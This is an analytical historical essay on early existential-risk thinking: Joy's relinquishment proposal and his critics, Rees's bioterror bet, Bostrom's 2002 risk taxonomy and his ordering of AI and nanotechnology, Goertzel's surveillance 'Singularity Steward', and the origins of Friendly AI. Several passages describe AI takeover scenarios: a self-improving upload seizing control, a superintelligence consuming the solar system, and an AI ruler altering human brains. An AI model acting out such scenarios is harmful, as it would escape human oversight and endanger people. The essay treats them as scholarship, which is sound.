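An attacker would need a bomb for every city but might need to release only one replicator, which he could do without an arsenal or a state behind him. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and thought it lucky that Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

The two columns overlap more than Joy admitted. Smallpox also copies itself, and armies had worked on it long before genetic engineering. Nor was knowledge alone enough for mass killing in 2000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993 it killed nobody. Joy's contrast fits the direction of the technologies better than their state when he wrote.

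Joy said little about how an accident or attack would kill everyone, apart from quoting Drexler on replicators that could reduce the biosphere to dust. He relied on others' estimates of the risk, citing the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

### Relinquishment and its precedents

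Joy considered two other ways to escape the danger. One was to settle in space, but he asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, and thought the settlers might take their troubles with them. The other was to build shields, such as Drexler's patrolling machines. Joy expected these to be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop, partly because they might attack harmless life.

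That left relinquishment, which Joy defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The government had realised that such weapons took great effort to create but would be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. International treaties then banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

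Joy knew that enforcement would be hard. Inspectors would have to visit companies as well as military laboratories, and check computer networks. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and freedom as a result.

The precedents support a narrower proposal than Joy's. The United States stopped making germ weapons, but research on germs continued, and the 1972 treaty allows it for peaceful and protective purposes. A country with nuclear weapons also had little need of biological ones, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up products that he expected to be enormously profitable. The 1972 treaty provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated on it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added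 inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty has done better, but it deals with stockpiles, which are much easier to find than knowledge. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, with inspectors watching.

### Did Joy leave society out?

In mid-April, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied technology and society at Berkeley. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home. Those futurists had not accounted for the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties that together slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable until boycotts and protests began.

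Brown and Duguid also thought that Joy skipped the hard steps, and joked that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They argued that nobody had planned a route from simulated nanomachines to real ones, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. They were right about nanotechnology but less accurate about machine learning, since programs now learn to converse and write software, abilities they considered far off.

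Their central objection is only partly fair. Joy did write about treaties, inspection and professional ethics, but as things people ought to create rather than forces already at work. His forecast therefore describes what happens if nobody responds. But their examples are technologies that gave people time to respond. A nuclear power station is large, expensive and visible, and people survived the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and could learn from them. A boycott can ruin a company that sells modified maize, but it has no effect on somebody who wants to release a plague.

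Brown and Duguid gave Joy some credit at the end. They grouped him with Malthus and Wells as a writer of "self-unfulfilling prophecies", warnings that help to prevent what they predict. Wells is an awkward example, because his novel about atomic war did not prevent the atomic bomb and may have helped to inspire it through Szilard. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) conceded that self-replication made the new technologies a profound challenge.

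### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he agreed that ordinary laboratories would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb. He disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up.

He argued that abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology would not work, because nanotechnology results from thousands of unconnected projects that each make something smaller. A broad ban would drive the research underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment, a restriction already in the Foresight Institute's guidelines. They would also not build machines that carried their own copying instructions. In Ralph Merkle's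 "broadcast architecture", a replicator has to get those instructions from a central computer, so it cannot copy itself if the computer stops sending them.

These rules would cost manufacturers very little, so many might follow them, and they would prevent some accidents. But someone who wants to kill people would leave the central computer out of the design. Kurzweil relied on defences and surveillance against such people. He took comfort from computer viruses, whose damage was less than 0.1% of the benefit from the networks they infected. That comparison is reassuring about average losses but tells us little about the risk of extinction, because people recover from a bad computer virus and repair the software afterwards.

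Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their readers may have supposed. Joy never said exactly which knowledge people should stop pursuing, and in places he wrote only of relinquishing "certain" technologies. In October 2005, after researchers had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and published its genetic sequence, Joy and Kurzweil wrote together in the *New York Times* that publishing the sequence was extremely foolish.

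Other critics doubted that anyone could choose what to relinquish. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos as arguing that people still cannot tell whether cars are good on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. But people could decide to relinquish an invention without judging its overall value if they knew that it might kill everyone and that they could manage without it.

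### More's objection that delay costs lives

On the extropians' mailing list, Ken Clements expected Joy's essay to be "a watershed event". Another member, M. E. Smith, predicted that many on the list would object to Joy's belief that people could and should prevent the end of humanity. Some extropians hoped humanity would end in a different way, with people becoming something greater.

Their best-known reply came from Max More, a philosopher who had founded the group. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he complained that Joy had frightened the public without reading what others had written. This was unfair, since Joy had discussed Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil at length. More also got the story of the hotel bar wrong, putting Moravec in Searle's place.

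More's practical argument was that six billion people would never agree to give up such useful technologies. If only the responsible ones did, the hateful and ambitious would be left with the most powerful weapons. To see when this defeats relinquishment, suppose that the risk of extinction is 30% if nobody gives anything up. If everyone complies it falls to 10%, but if only the careful comply it rises to 40%. With a chance *s* that everyone complies, the risk is

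0.1*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 − 0.3*s*,

which is below 30% only if *s* is more than one third. These figures are invented. More put *s* at practically zero, so he thought an attempt would do harm. Someone who believes that partial compliance would at least slow everybody down would not accept the 40%, and could then favour an attempt even if it had little chance of full success.

More argued on moral grounds that new medical technologies could save billions of people from disease and old age, and he called ordinary death the "serial extinction" of humanity. These deaths are a real loss, and Joy said too little about them, but they differ from extinction. When people die one at a time, others are born and the survivors can still find cures, which is impossible after an extinction. More also admitted that survival was not his highest value, so evidence about risk alone could not settle his disagreement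 with Joy. He would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances, because he found "mere survival" inadequate without the search for knowledge and the drive to surpass human limits.

### Why Joy would not race

Joy and Yudkowsky both expected people to build self-copying weapons within a few decades, and both thought active shields hopeless. Yudkowsky concluded that people must hurry to build a superhuman AI. Joy, however, thought people might still be able to stop the dangerous technologies, and he did not believe that any of the proposed rescuers would end the danger. He also considered superhuman machines a threat, so he thought building them sooner would only bring another disaster closer.

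According to More, in an interview Joy compared himself to Einstein writing to Roosevelt in 1939. The Franck committee would be a better comparison, because Joy wanted to prevent a race rather than urge a government to win one, as Einstein's letter had.

Joy did not address the race argument at its strongest point, because he treated the three technologies as a single package and did not consider an agreement that stopped only one of them. If inspectors could find large computers but not secret nanotechnology laboratories, a treaty might hold back AI while people went on developing nanotechnology weapons. Anyone who shared Yudkowsky's hopes for AI would think such a treaty worse than none. Joy could answer that the AI might kill everybody too, but he would still need to decide which technology was better to have first.

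The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes Kurzweil again describing a race. He claimed that pursuing relinquishment broadly would distract people from building defences, and said, "This is a race, and there is no alternative."

### Rees's even odds

The British cosmologist Martin Rees, who held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal, published his own warning in 2003 as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He explained in *Times Higher Education* that cosmology had sharpened his concern, because astronomers know how much time lies ahead for life to develop. His subject was wider than Joy's and included war, terrorism, laboratory accidents, environmental damage and physics experiments that might in theory destroy the Earth.

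The book became famous for Rees's estimate that "our present civilisation on earth" has no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100, as quoted in Tickell (2003), *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The estimate is about the survival of civilisation rather than the species. It would count a collapse as a failure to survive even if people recovered after 200 years, though such a collapse would be neither an extinction nor an existential disaster.

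His publishers blurred the difference. They gave the British edition the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival" and, according to Tickell, dropped the question mark that originally followed the title. The bookseller QBD Books, in *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, still advertises the book with the claim that "our species" has only an even chance. The blurb for the American edition, *Our final hour* (Rees, 2003), gives the same odds for humanity. The New York Press reviewer, in *Smile!*, correctly wrote of "our civilization", but fifteen years later the interviewer in Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future* again recalled the forecast as being about humanity.

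Rees reached this number by judgement rather than calculation, and Tickell had more faith in human good sense. The number is also hard to check. If the risk is the same every year, an even chance of civilisation lasting from 2003 to 2100 means a risk of about 0.7% a year, and about an 85% chance of lasting until 2026. Civilisation's survival to 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against Rees's estimate, since it was almost as likely under his odds as it would have been with no danger at all.

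### The million-casualty bet

Rees first wrote about the dangers of biotechnology in 2002, as a non-expert, and found that some better-informed colleagues were more worried than he was. On Long Bets, a website where people stake money for charity, he predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack, and casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment.

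Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing such a disaster. He especially feared loners who think like the people who write computer viruses, whose limited success had comforted Kurzweil. He also thought governments could enforce rules on biotechnology no better than they enforce drug laws, which supports his fear but also counts against Joy's remedy.

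The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, for $400. He argued that pessimists win respect by sounding serious, and that the odds are against any extreme event that has never happened. Past bioterrorists had killed very few people. His main argument was that hardly anyone wants senseless destruction on this scale, and only a small fraction of those people have the skill and discipline to cause it.

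Pinker's last argument works only as long as the skill stays rare. If one person in ten million would release a plague if able to, that is about 800 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.08. If better tools raise that share to one in 100, the expected number is eight. Past experience supported Pinker, but Rees was worried about how fast the share of people with the skill would grow.

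Covid-19 killed about 1.8 million people in 2020, and The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021) prematurely declared Rees the winner of the bet. Rees and Pinker explained in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021) that the bet excluded pandemics that emerge naturally, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

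They later adopted a test and a deadline that the forecasting site Metaculus had set for the question of the virus's origin. Pinker won by that test, as he explained in a letter to *The Spectator*, although he agreed that his winning "does not resolve the scientific question". The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, had already argued in The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* that the wrong man would probably win. Twenty-three members of a World Health Organization advisory group write in *COVID’s origins*, an article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but they are not yet certain. The Trump administration insists that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and senators were still arguing about it in July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

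Even if Rees had clearly won his bet, it would have shown little about extinction, because a million casualties is only about one in 7,800 of the people alive in 2020. Civilisation survived the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed far more than a million people.

### What the warnings changed

Joy's essay most clearly affected who took part in the discussion. Joy spoke at events of the Aspen Institute and on CNN. In *Rants & Raves* (2000), the letters page of *Wired*, the editors reported an "overwhelming outpouring" of responses, though they had an interest in saying so. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, was still explaining the essay to readers of a local newspaper in October. The extropians had debated these dangers among themselves for years, but now they had to send a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), to reach the same public. Kurzweil thought Joy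 drew attention because of his standing as a technologist, since the warnings were not entirely new.

No government adopted relinquishment as Joy described it, and the United States kept increasing its spending on nanotechnology. But in December 2003 Congress passed a law ordering a study of whether the field needed rules on self-replicating machines, on defences against them and on the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. These topics closely resemble Joy's concerns, but Drexler and Kurzweil had raised them too, and nobody has shown whose warnings Congress had in mind.

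Governments came closer to Kurzweil's version. In 2011 two research groups made the H5N1 influenza virus spread more easily, to prepare for natural mutations. The US government stopped funding such work in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that somebody could build smallpox. Rees compared these disputes with the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where leading molecular biologists agreed not to do certain experiments. He doubted that such an agreement would hold now that research was more global and commercial.

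Joy left Sun in 2003 and became a venture capitalist. In 2006 his firm started a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and biological attacks, the kind of protection he had once thought would come too late. Rees turned to research on the dangers themselves and cofounded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, as the centre notes in its introduction to an interview with him.

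## Existential risk becomes a field of study, 1983–2004

Before 2000, most people who warned of human extinction focused on the one danger they knew well. Physicists wrote about nuclear bombs, atmospheric scientists about smoke from nuclear war, and Drexler's readers about self-replicating machines. Isaac Asimov had surveyed many possible disasters in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which Beard and Torres consider the first non-fiction book on the subject, but no field developed from it.

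Geology made the idea of global catastrophe more respectable. For more than a century, most geologists had doubted that global catastrophes happened, and suspected that apparent sudden mass extinctions only reflected gaps in the fossil record. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sun. Their proposal made it less fanciful to ask whether smoke from burning cities could have a similar effect. Scientists identified the asteroid's crater in Mexico ten years later.

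### The doomsday argument

In 1983 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed estimating humanity's prospects from people's place in history rather than from any particular danger. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie began writing about this "doomsday argument" in 1989 and defended it at length in his book *The End of the World* (1996).

Suppose that only two futures are possible. In one, humanity dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion people have lived. In the other, it lasts much longer and 100 trillion people live. Beard and Torres use these totals to explain the argument, and put the number of people born so far at between 60 and 100 billion. With an invented starting estimate, the reasoning goes as follows:

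1. After studying wars, germs and asteroids, you think that early extinction has a probability of 5%.
2. You treat yourself as a random sample from everyone who will ever live. If there are 200 billion people in all, your chance of having any particular place in the order of birth is 1 in 200 billion. If there are 100 trillion, it is 1 in 100 trillion.
3. Your actual place is therefore 500 times as probable if humanity dies out early.
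4. Bayes's rule tells you to multiply the odds by 500. Odds of 5 to 95 become 2,500 to 95, so early extinction now has a probability of about 96%.

The same reasoning is uncontroversial with lottery tickets. Someone who draws ticket number 7 from a box has good evidence that the box holds ten tickets rather than a thousand.

The main objection, which the Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks raised in 1992, is that you might never have existed, and you had more chances to exist if 100 trillion people live than if 200 billion do. On this view, your existence favours the long future by a factor of 500. This exactly cancels the effect of your early place in the order of birth, which favours the short future by the same factor, so the probability of early extinction goes back to 5%.

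Bostrom, who wrote a book on this kind of reasoning, rejected the objection because it would support conclusions that are far too strong. Two theories of the universe might fit every observation equally well, but one might imply a trillion times as many observers. If existing at all is evidence for more observers, a philosopher could declare the theory with more observers a trillion times as probable without any further observation. So both sides have to accept something that looks absurd. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom allowed that the doomsday argument might be sound in theory, but thought that our situation did not meet some of the conditions for using it.

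It is also unclear who counts as a member of the group. If people change so much that they no longer belong to it, then an early place in the order of birth suggests only that few more people like us will be born. That is equally consistent with transcension and extinction, as was the empty Earth in Vinge's novel.

Even someone who accepts the argument needs an initial estimate of the risk. If that estimate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 5%, the argument raises it to a little under 5%. Leslie therefore still had to go through the actual dangers one by one. Later writers usually say that his estimate of at least 30%, which Joy had quoted, covers the next five centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, a 30% total works out to about 7% per century.

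### Bostrom's map of disasters

Beard and Torres credit Leslie and Rees with helping to found the study of existential risk, but date its beginning as a unified field to the paper Bostrom published in 2002. Bostrom had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. People who had been worrying separately about nanotechnology, AI and the doomsday argument were now reading one another's work. In the paper's acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked Leslie, Freitas, Gubrud and Robin Hanson for comments, and Joy and the philosopher Peter Singer for discussions.

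His first step was to sort risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning whether those people can recover.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Moderate global warming | Existential disaster |

Existential risks need separate treatment because people cannot learn to manage them by trial and error, as they did with car accidents and epidemics. Protection against extinction also benefits everybody, whether or not they paid for it, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

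The third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom meant the best estimate people can make with what they know. By this standard, the Trinity test was the first existential risk humans created, even though the atmosphere could not have burned. It is less clear whose estimate should count, because the physicists disagreed about how seriously to take the danger.

He then divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

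| Class | What happens | The example he ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Somebody deliberately releases destructive replicators |
| Crunch | Humans live on but can never become posthuman | A civilisation collapses and lacks the resources to rebuild |
| Shriek | Posthumans appear, but achieve only a sliver of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind improves itself and takes over |
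| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything of value | Competition weeds out everyone who spends effort on anything unproductive |

Among the bangs, Bostrom ranked nuclear war second, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. As an example of bad programming, he imagined a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs.

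A cure for one kind of disaster may cause another. The whimper in the table comes from rapid evolution among minds that can copy themselves, in which minds with "hobbies" would lose ground to minds that did nothing but compete. Bostrom thought that perhaps only a single authority, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, could keep the others from being outcompeted. But a good deal would depend on who ran it, because an intolerant world government is one of his shrieks, and one that froze technology for good would be a crunch.

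#### At least 25%

Bostrom judged that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no date by which such a disaster might occur. His paper also described how one could estimate the probability of each disaster and combine the results, but he did not publish such a calculation, so readers cannot check how he arrived at 25%.

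Bostrom also looked for indirect evidence. Hanson had argued that, because nobody has visibly colonised the Galaxy, at least one step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely improbable. He called this step the Great Filter. If it lies in our past, perhaps at the origin of life, we have already been lucky. If it lies ahead, almost every civilisation fails at about our stage. Bostrom concluded that finding traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news, because it would make the early steps look easy and the filter more likely to lie ahead. This is consistent with Sagan's expectation that a message from space would be good news, since only a civilisation that had passed the filter could send one.

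Bostrom did not think people could take much comfort from having survived so far. Even if disasters wiped out life on nearly every planet like ours, the only observers left would be on the planets that escaped, looking back on a history without extinction.

### Changing the order of arrival

The paper's best-known practical proposal is differential technological development. Bostrom thought that people probably could not prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast it arrived and perhaps what arrived before it. He therefore proposed trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to arrive before new biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology to arrive before many independent powers could use it to attack.

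Bostrom did not think this would always be enough. If a laboratory built the first assembler before any defence existed, he wanted a coalition of countries to restrict its use and monitor everybody. The coalition would put pressure on any country that refused to join and use force as a last resort. He argued that developing the technology without adequate regulation should itself count as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

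#### Should superintelligence come first?

Bostrom wanted superintelligence, among other technologies, to come early. Like Yudkowsky two years before him, he thought it should come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up the design of defences, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and the first reliable shield. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. And people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so they might as well have its help with the other dangers.

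He allowed one main exception. If it was important for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human mind instead of an artificial one, nanotechnology might have to come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

To see what the ordering claim depends on, suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of existential disaster whenever it arrives. Suppose also that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk if it comes first, but only 1% if a superintelligence that has turned out well is there to help. Humanity has to survive both, so the total risk is one minus the product of the two chances of survival.

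- With AI first, it is 1 − (0.80 × 0.99), or 20.8%.
- With nanotechnology first, it is 1 − (0.90 × 0.80), or 28%.

If the AI risk is the same in either order, AI first is clearly better. But if nanotechnology comes first, researchers have more time to work on AI safety. If they halve the AI risk to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first falls to 1 − (0.90 × 0.90), or 19%, which makes it the safer order. The table adds two other cases.

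| Assumption | Total risk, AI first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk is 20% in either order | 20.8% | 28% |
| Extra time halves the later AI risk to 10% | 20.8% | 19% |
| Powerful hardware raises the later AI risk to 30% | 20.8% | 37% |
| Hurrying to be first raises the early AI risk to 30% | 30.7% | 28% |

All these figures are invented. Which technology should come first depends not only on AI's advantage as a protector but also on how the risk from AI changes with the date. In this example, nanotechnology should come first if the extra time brings the AI risk below 12%. Having to face the danger "no matter what" is a reason to prepare for it, but the danger may still be larger in some decades than in others.

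The third row supports Bostrom. Nanotechnology might supply enormously fast computers, and somebody could use them to build a powerful AI without understanding it, which was Yudkowsky's fallback plan. So developing nanotechnology first might not provide extra years for undisturbed safety research.

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to act on the claim by hurrying AI. If hurrying raises the early risk above about 27%, AI first becomes the worse order, even though the machine, once it works, protects people as well as before. The table also leaves out delaying both technologies, which might be better than either order if it were possible.

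### Safety against speed

In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 article in the journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom considered what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The opening reads like an argument for haste. By the estimates that Beard and Torres report, the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, might contain 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, the supercluster would have room for 10<sup>23</sup> people a century, and perhaps 10<sup>38</sup> if they were minds running on computers. Each century of delay wastes the opportunity for that many lives.

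He nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last a billion years, starting ten million years late loses only 1% of it. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point loses just as much on average. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible should therefore accept a delay of about ten million years, far longer than any people are likely to consider, to make humanity one percentage point safer.

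This removes one motive for hurrying, the wish to enjoy the benefits sooner. It does not answer the race argument, whose supporters want to hurry because they expect something else to kill everyone in the meantime. Bostrom could consistently hold that safety matters far more than speed and that an early superintelligence would be safer, though only the second claim depends on forecasts about technology.

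The ten-million-year figure also depends on counting people who may never exist equally with people who do. The philosopher Jan Narveson objected to this form of utilitarianism, saying that he was in favour of making people happy, "but neutral about making happy people". For someone who counts only people now alive, and expects the new technology to save them from death, a one-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of only about a year, as it was when Yudkowsky wanted AI in order to stop people dying. A difference in ethics alone therefore changes the acceptable delay ten-million-fold.

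Bostrom knew about this difficulty and accepted in the article that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to want speed. He had pointed out in the 2002 paper that if a good future must include most of today's people, even a smooth transition that takes eighty years is an existential disaster, but he left the question open.

### Goertzel's two AIs

Goertzel's essay of February 2004, which praises Bostrom's paper in a footnote, discussed how to respond to the same dangers. Besides giving up the technology or changing the culture, he considered four ways to stop anyone from destroying all life: building safeguards, altering the human brain, handing dangerous technologies to AIs more rational than humans, or building AIs whose main task was to prevent anyone from gaining destructive power. He found safeguards somewhat plausible and thought the last three the most likely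 to succeed.

He doubted that safeguards would work, because a single hard-to-guard technology would be enough to kill everybody. They would require surveillance of the entire world, and he expected hackers and terrorists to find ways around it. He also thought opponents of technology were more likely to halt it through terrorism that destroyed civilisation than by persuading people to give it up.

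This left two serious options, which Goertzel nicknamed "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother".

The first is an AI that freely rewrites itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. Its builders would give it the aim of increasing happiness, growth and choice throughout the universe. Goertzel suspected that broad principles like these would survive repeated rewriting, but that a specific rule like "be nice to humans" would not. He had no evidence for this and said researchers would have to test it on simpler systems.

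Even if he was right, the principles offer people limited protection. Under them, when two beings' wishes conflict, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. An ordinary human would have a weak case against a being with a far greater capacity for both.

The second option is an AI ruler, or "Singularity Steward". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people but would not try to improve itself. Its task would be to keep human life roughly as it is, with less disease and poverty. It would search surveillance data for anyone building assemblers or self-improving AIs, and might scan brains worldwide for thoughts of doing so. Goertzel could imagine it altering the brains of rebellious AI researchers in extreme cases. He disliked the idea, but thought it might be best if nobody could soon work out what a self-improving AI would do.

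A steward that never lifted its restrictions would be a crunch in Bostrom's scheme. Goertzel wanted it to allow slow research with selected scientists, and to permit a transcension only once the steward and the vast majority of people agreed. He saw that politics might spoil this plan, since the most likely builder was a power bloc pursuing its own interests. The steward would also have to be powerful and hard to deceive in order to outwit every clever person who wanted to build a forbidden machine, and people would need to be sure of its goals before they switched it on. Goertzel thought a stable AI would be much easier to design than a growing one. Its designers would still have to solve much of the problem that the steward was meant to postpone.

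Goertzel preferred the first option but did not commit to it. He proposed to experiment quickly with AIs below human level, discuss the results with the public, and then choose. If self-improving AI looked too frightening, people should build the steward. If its dangers seemed acceptable "as compared to other dangers", they should build self-improving AI as fast as possible. This plan keeps the race argument but adds a test before the rush to build, which improves on Yudkowsky's plan of 2000. But the test would use weak systems to predict strong ones, and Goertzel conceded that it could have only limited value, since a transcension might overturn everything people had learned before it.

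He also wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of freedom, joy and growth was "a lot more important" than whether the human race continued for millions of years.

### Whose potential?

The strongest criticism of the new field came later, from people inside it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field's founders built their own values into the definition of existential risk. They call the founders' outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines transhumanism, the utilitarian wish for as many happy lives as possible, and strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best effects on the very distant future.

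Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition puts a future in which humans live sustainably and fairly for another billion years, but without major technological progress, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. They suspect few people would agree. As evidence that the founding outlook is unusual, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They also note that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians.

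They object to a small and unusual group deciding which risks everyone else has to take, though they do not claim that an unpopular view must be false. They propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of what kind of society is worth having. This separation would have been useful in the dispute over the order of technologies. Two people could agree on every figure in the table above and still disagree about what to do, because only one of them counts a permanent halt to technology as a disaster.

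The best reply is that nearly everyone can oppose extinction without first agreeing on the ideal future. Beard and Torres observe that causing extinction seems to be wrong under every mainstream ethical theory. Toby Ord offered a fuller defence in *The Precipice* (2020). He defined existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, but left open what that potential is. He argued that people should first make themselves safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future.

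Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot protect their potential without some idea of what it is. They would have to know, for example, whether a world without industry has lost its potential. This is a good objection when the danger is stagnation or an unwelcome form of government. It is much weaker when the danger is replicators that eat the biosphere, since those would end every kind of future anyone has proposed. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction is the easier case.

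#### Is technology unstoppable?

Cremer and Kemp's other main target is technological determinism, the belief that technologies arrive more or less inevitably. They ask why scholars so rarely discuss how to stop new technology if most of the danger comes from it. They also doubt that differential development is more practical than a ban, which might be simpler. Differential development would require somebody to know years in advance which unbuilt technologies were dangerous, and then to slow some and speed up others worldwide, even though the technologies depend on one another.

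They cite weather modification as a case where restraint worked. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty prohibited hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. The example shows that states can give up a military technology, though this one may have been easy to give up because it had not worked very well.

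The charge of determinism fits the founders unevenly. Bostrom limited his claim to technologies with large commercial potential and was willing to threaten force to hold back assemblers for a time, so he didn't think technology was unstoppable. But he also counted a permanent failure to develop as a disaster, which gave him a reason to find restraint unattractive as well as difficult. Readers can't easily tell how much each reason contributed, which supports Cremer and Kemp's request that authors state their values openly. They concede that Bostrom's early definition is at least transparent.

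Cremer and Kemp also worry about what frightened governments might do with the idea of extinction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took 45 days to pass a law that greatly widened its powers of surveillance and detention. Fear of nuclear war had earlier led Americans to let a single person order a launch. Cremer and Kemp think that others could easily misuse the founders' reasoning, though they do not accuse the founders of wanting tyranny. Bostrom's case for preventive force, for example, might be right in the emergency he described, where everyone knows that a country is about to release something lethal. But in a real crisis, the government that wanted to attack would also be the one describing the emergency.

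#### Later waves

Beard and Torres describe these founders as the first of three overlapping waves. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that from about 2009 tried to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. This wave brought many more researchers and far more funding. Its members prioritized problems that were important, neglected and solvable, which led many to work on AI. The third wave drew in people who study disasters, the environment and public policy, and who hold a wider range of moral views. Scholars have moved between the waves, and the later ones did not replace the first.

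The waves also differ in method. Leslie and Bostrom listed causes, such as an engineered virus or a hostile machine, and looked for ways to prevent each one. Researchers in the third wave ask how a shock spreads and why a society is vulnerable to it. A volcanic eruption too small to threaten the species might still cut off food or power supplies that another crisis had already weakened.

This matters for the race argument, in which one technology threatens disaster and another could prevent it. The calculation about AI and nanotechnology likewise treats each as a single risk that people either survive or don't. It leaves out nuclear war, which may become more likely if a race to build the protective technology makes governments more hostile to one another.

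## From hastening AI to warning against it, 2000–2025

Yudkowsky had described a race between superhuman AI and nanotechnological weapons, and in 2000 he and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute to help the AI arrive first. By 2025 he and the institute's president, Nate Soares, were asking governments to stop anyone in the world from building such an AI, by force if necessary.

According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's first official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The January 2000 plan had mostly assumed that the AI would be kind. Over the next year and a half, Yudkowsky tried to work out how to make it kind.

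### What "Creating Friendly AI" proposed

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called an AI "Friendly" if it benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He assumed that people could not forcibly restrain a machine much more intelligent than they were, so it would have to want to be Friendly.

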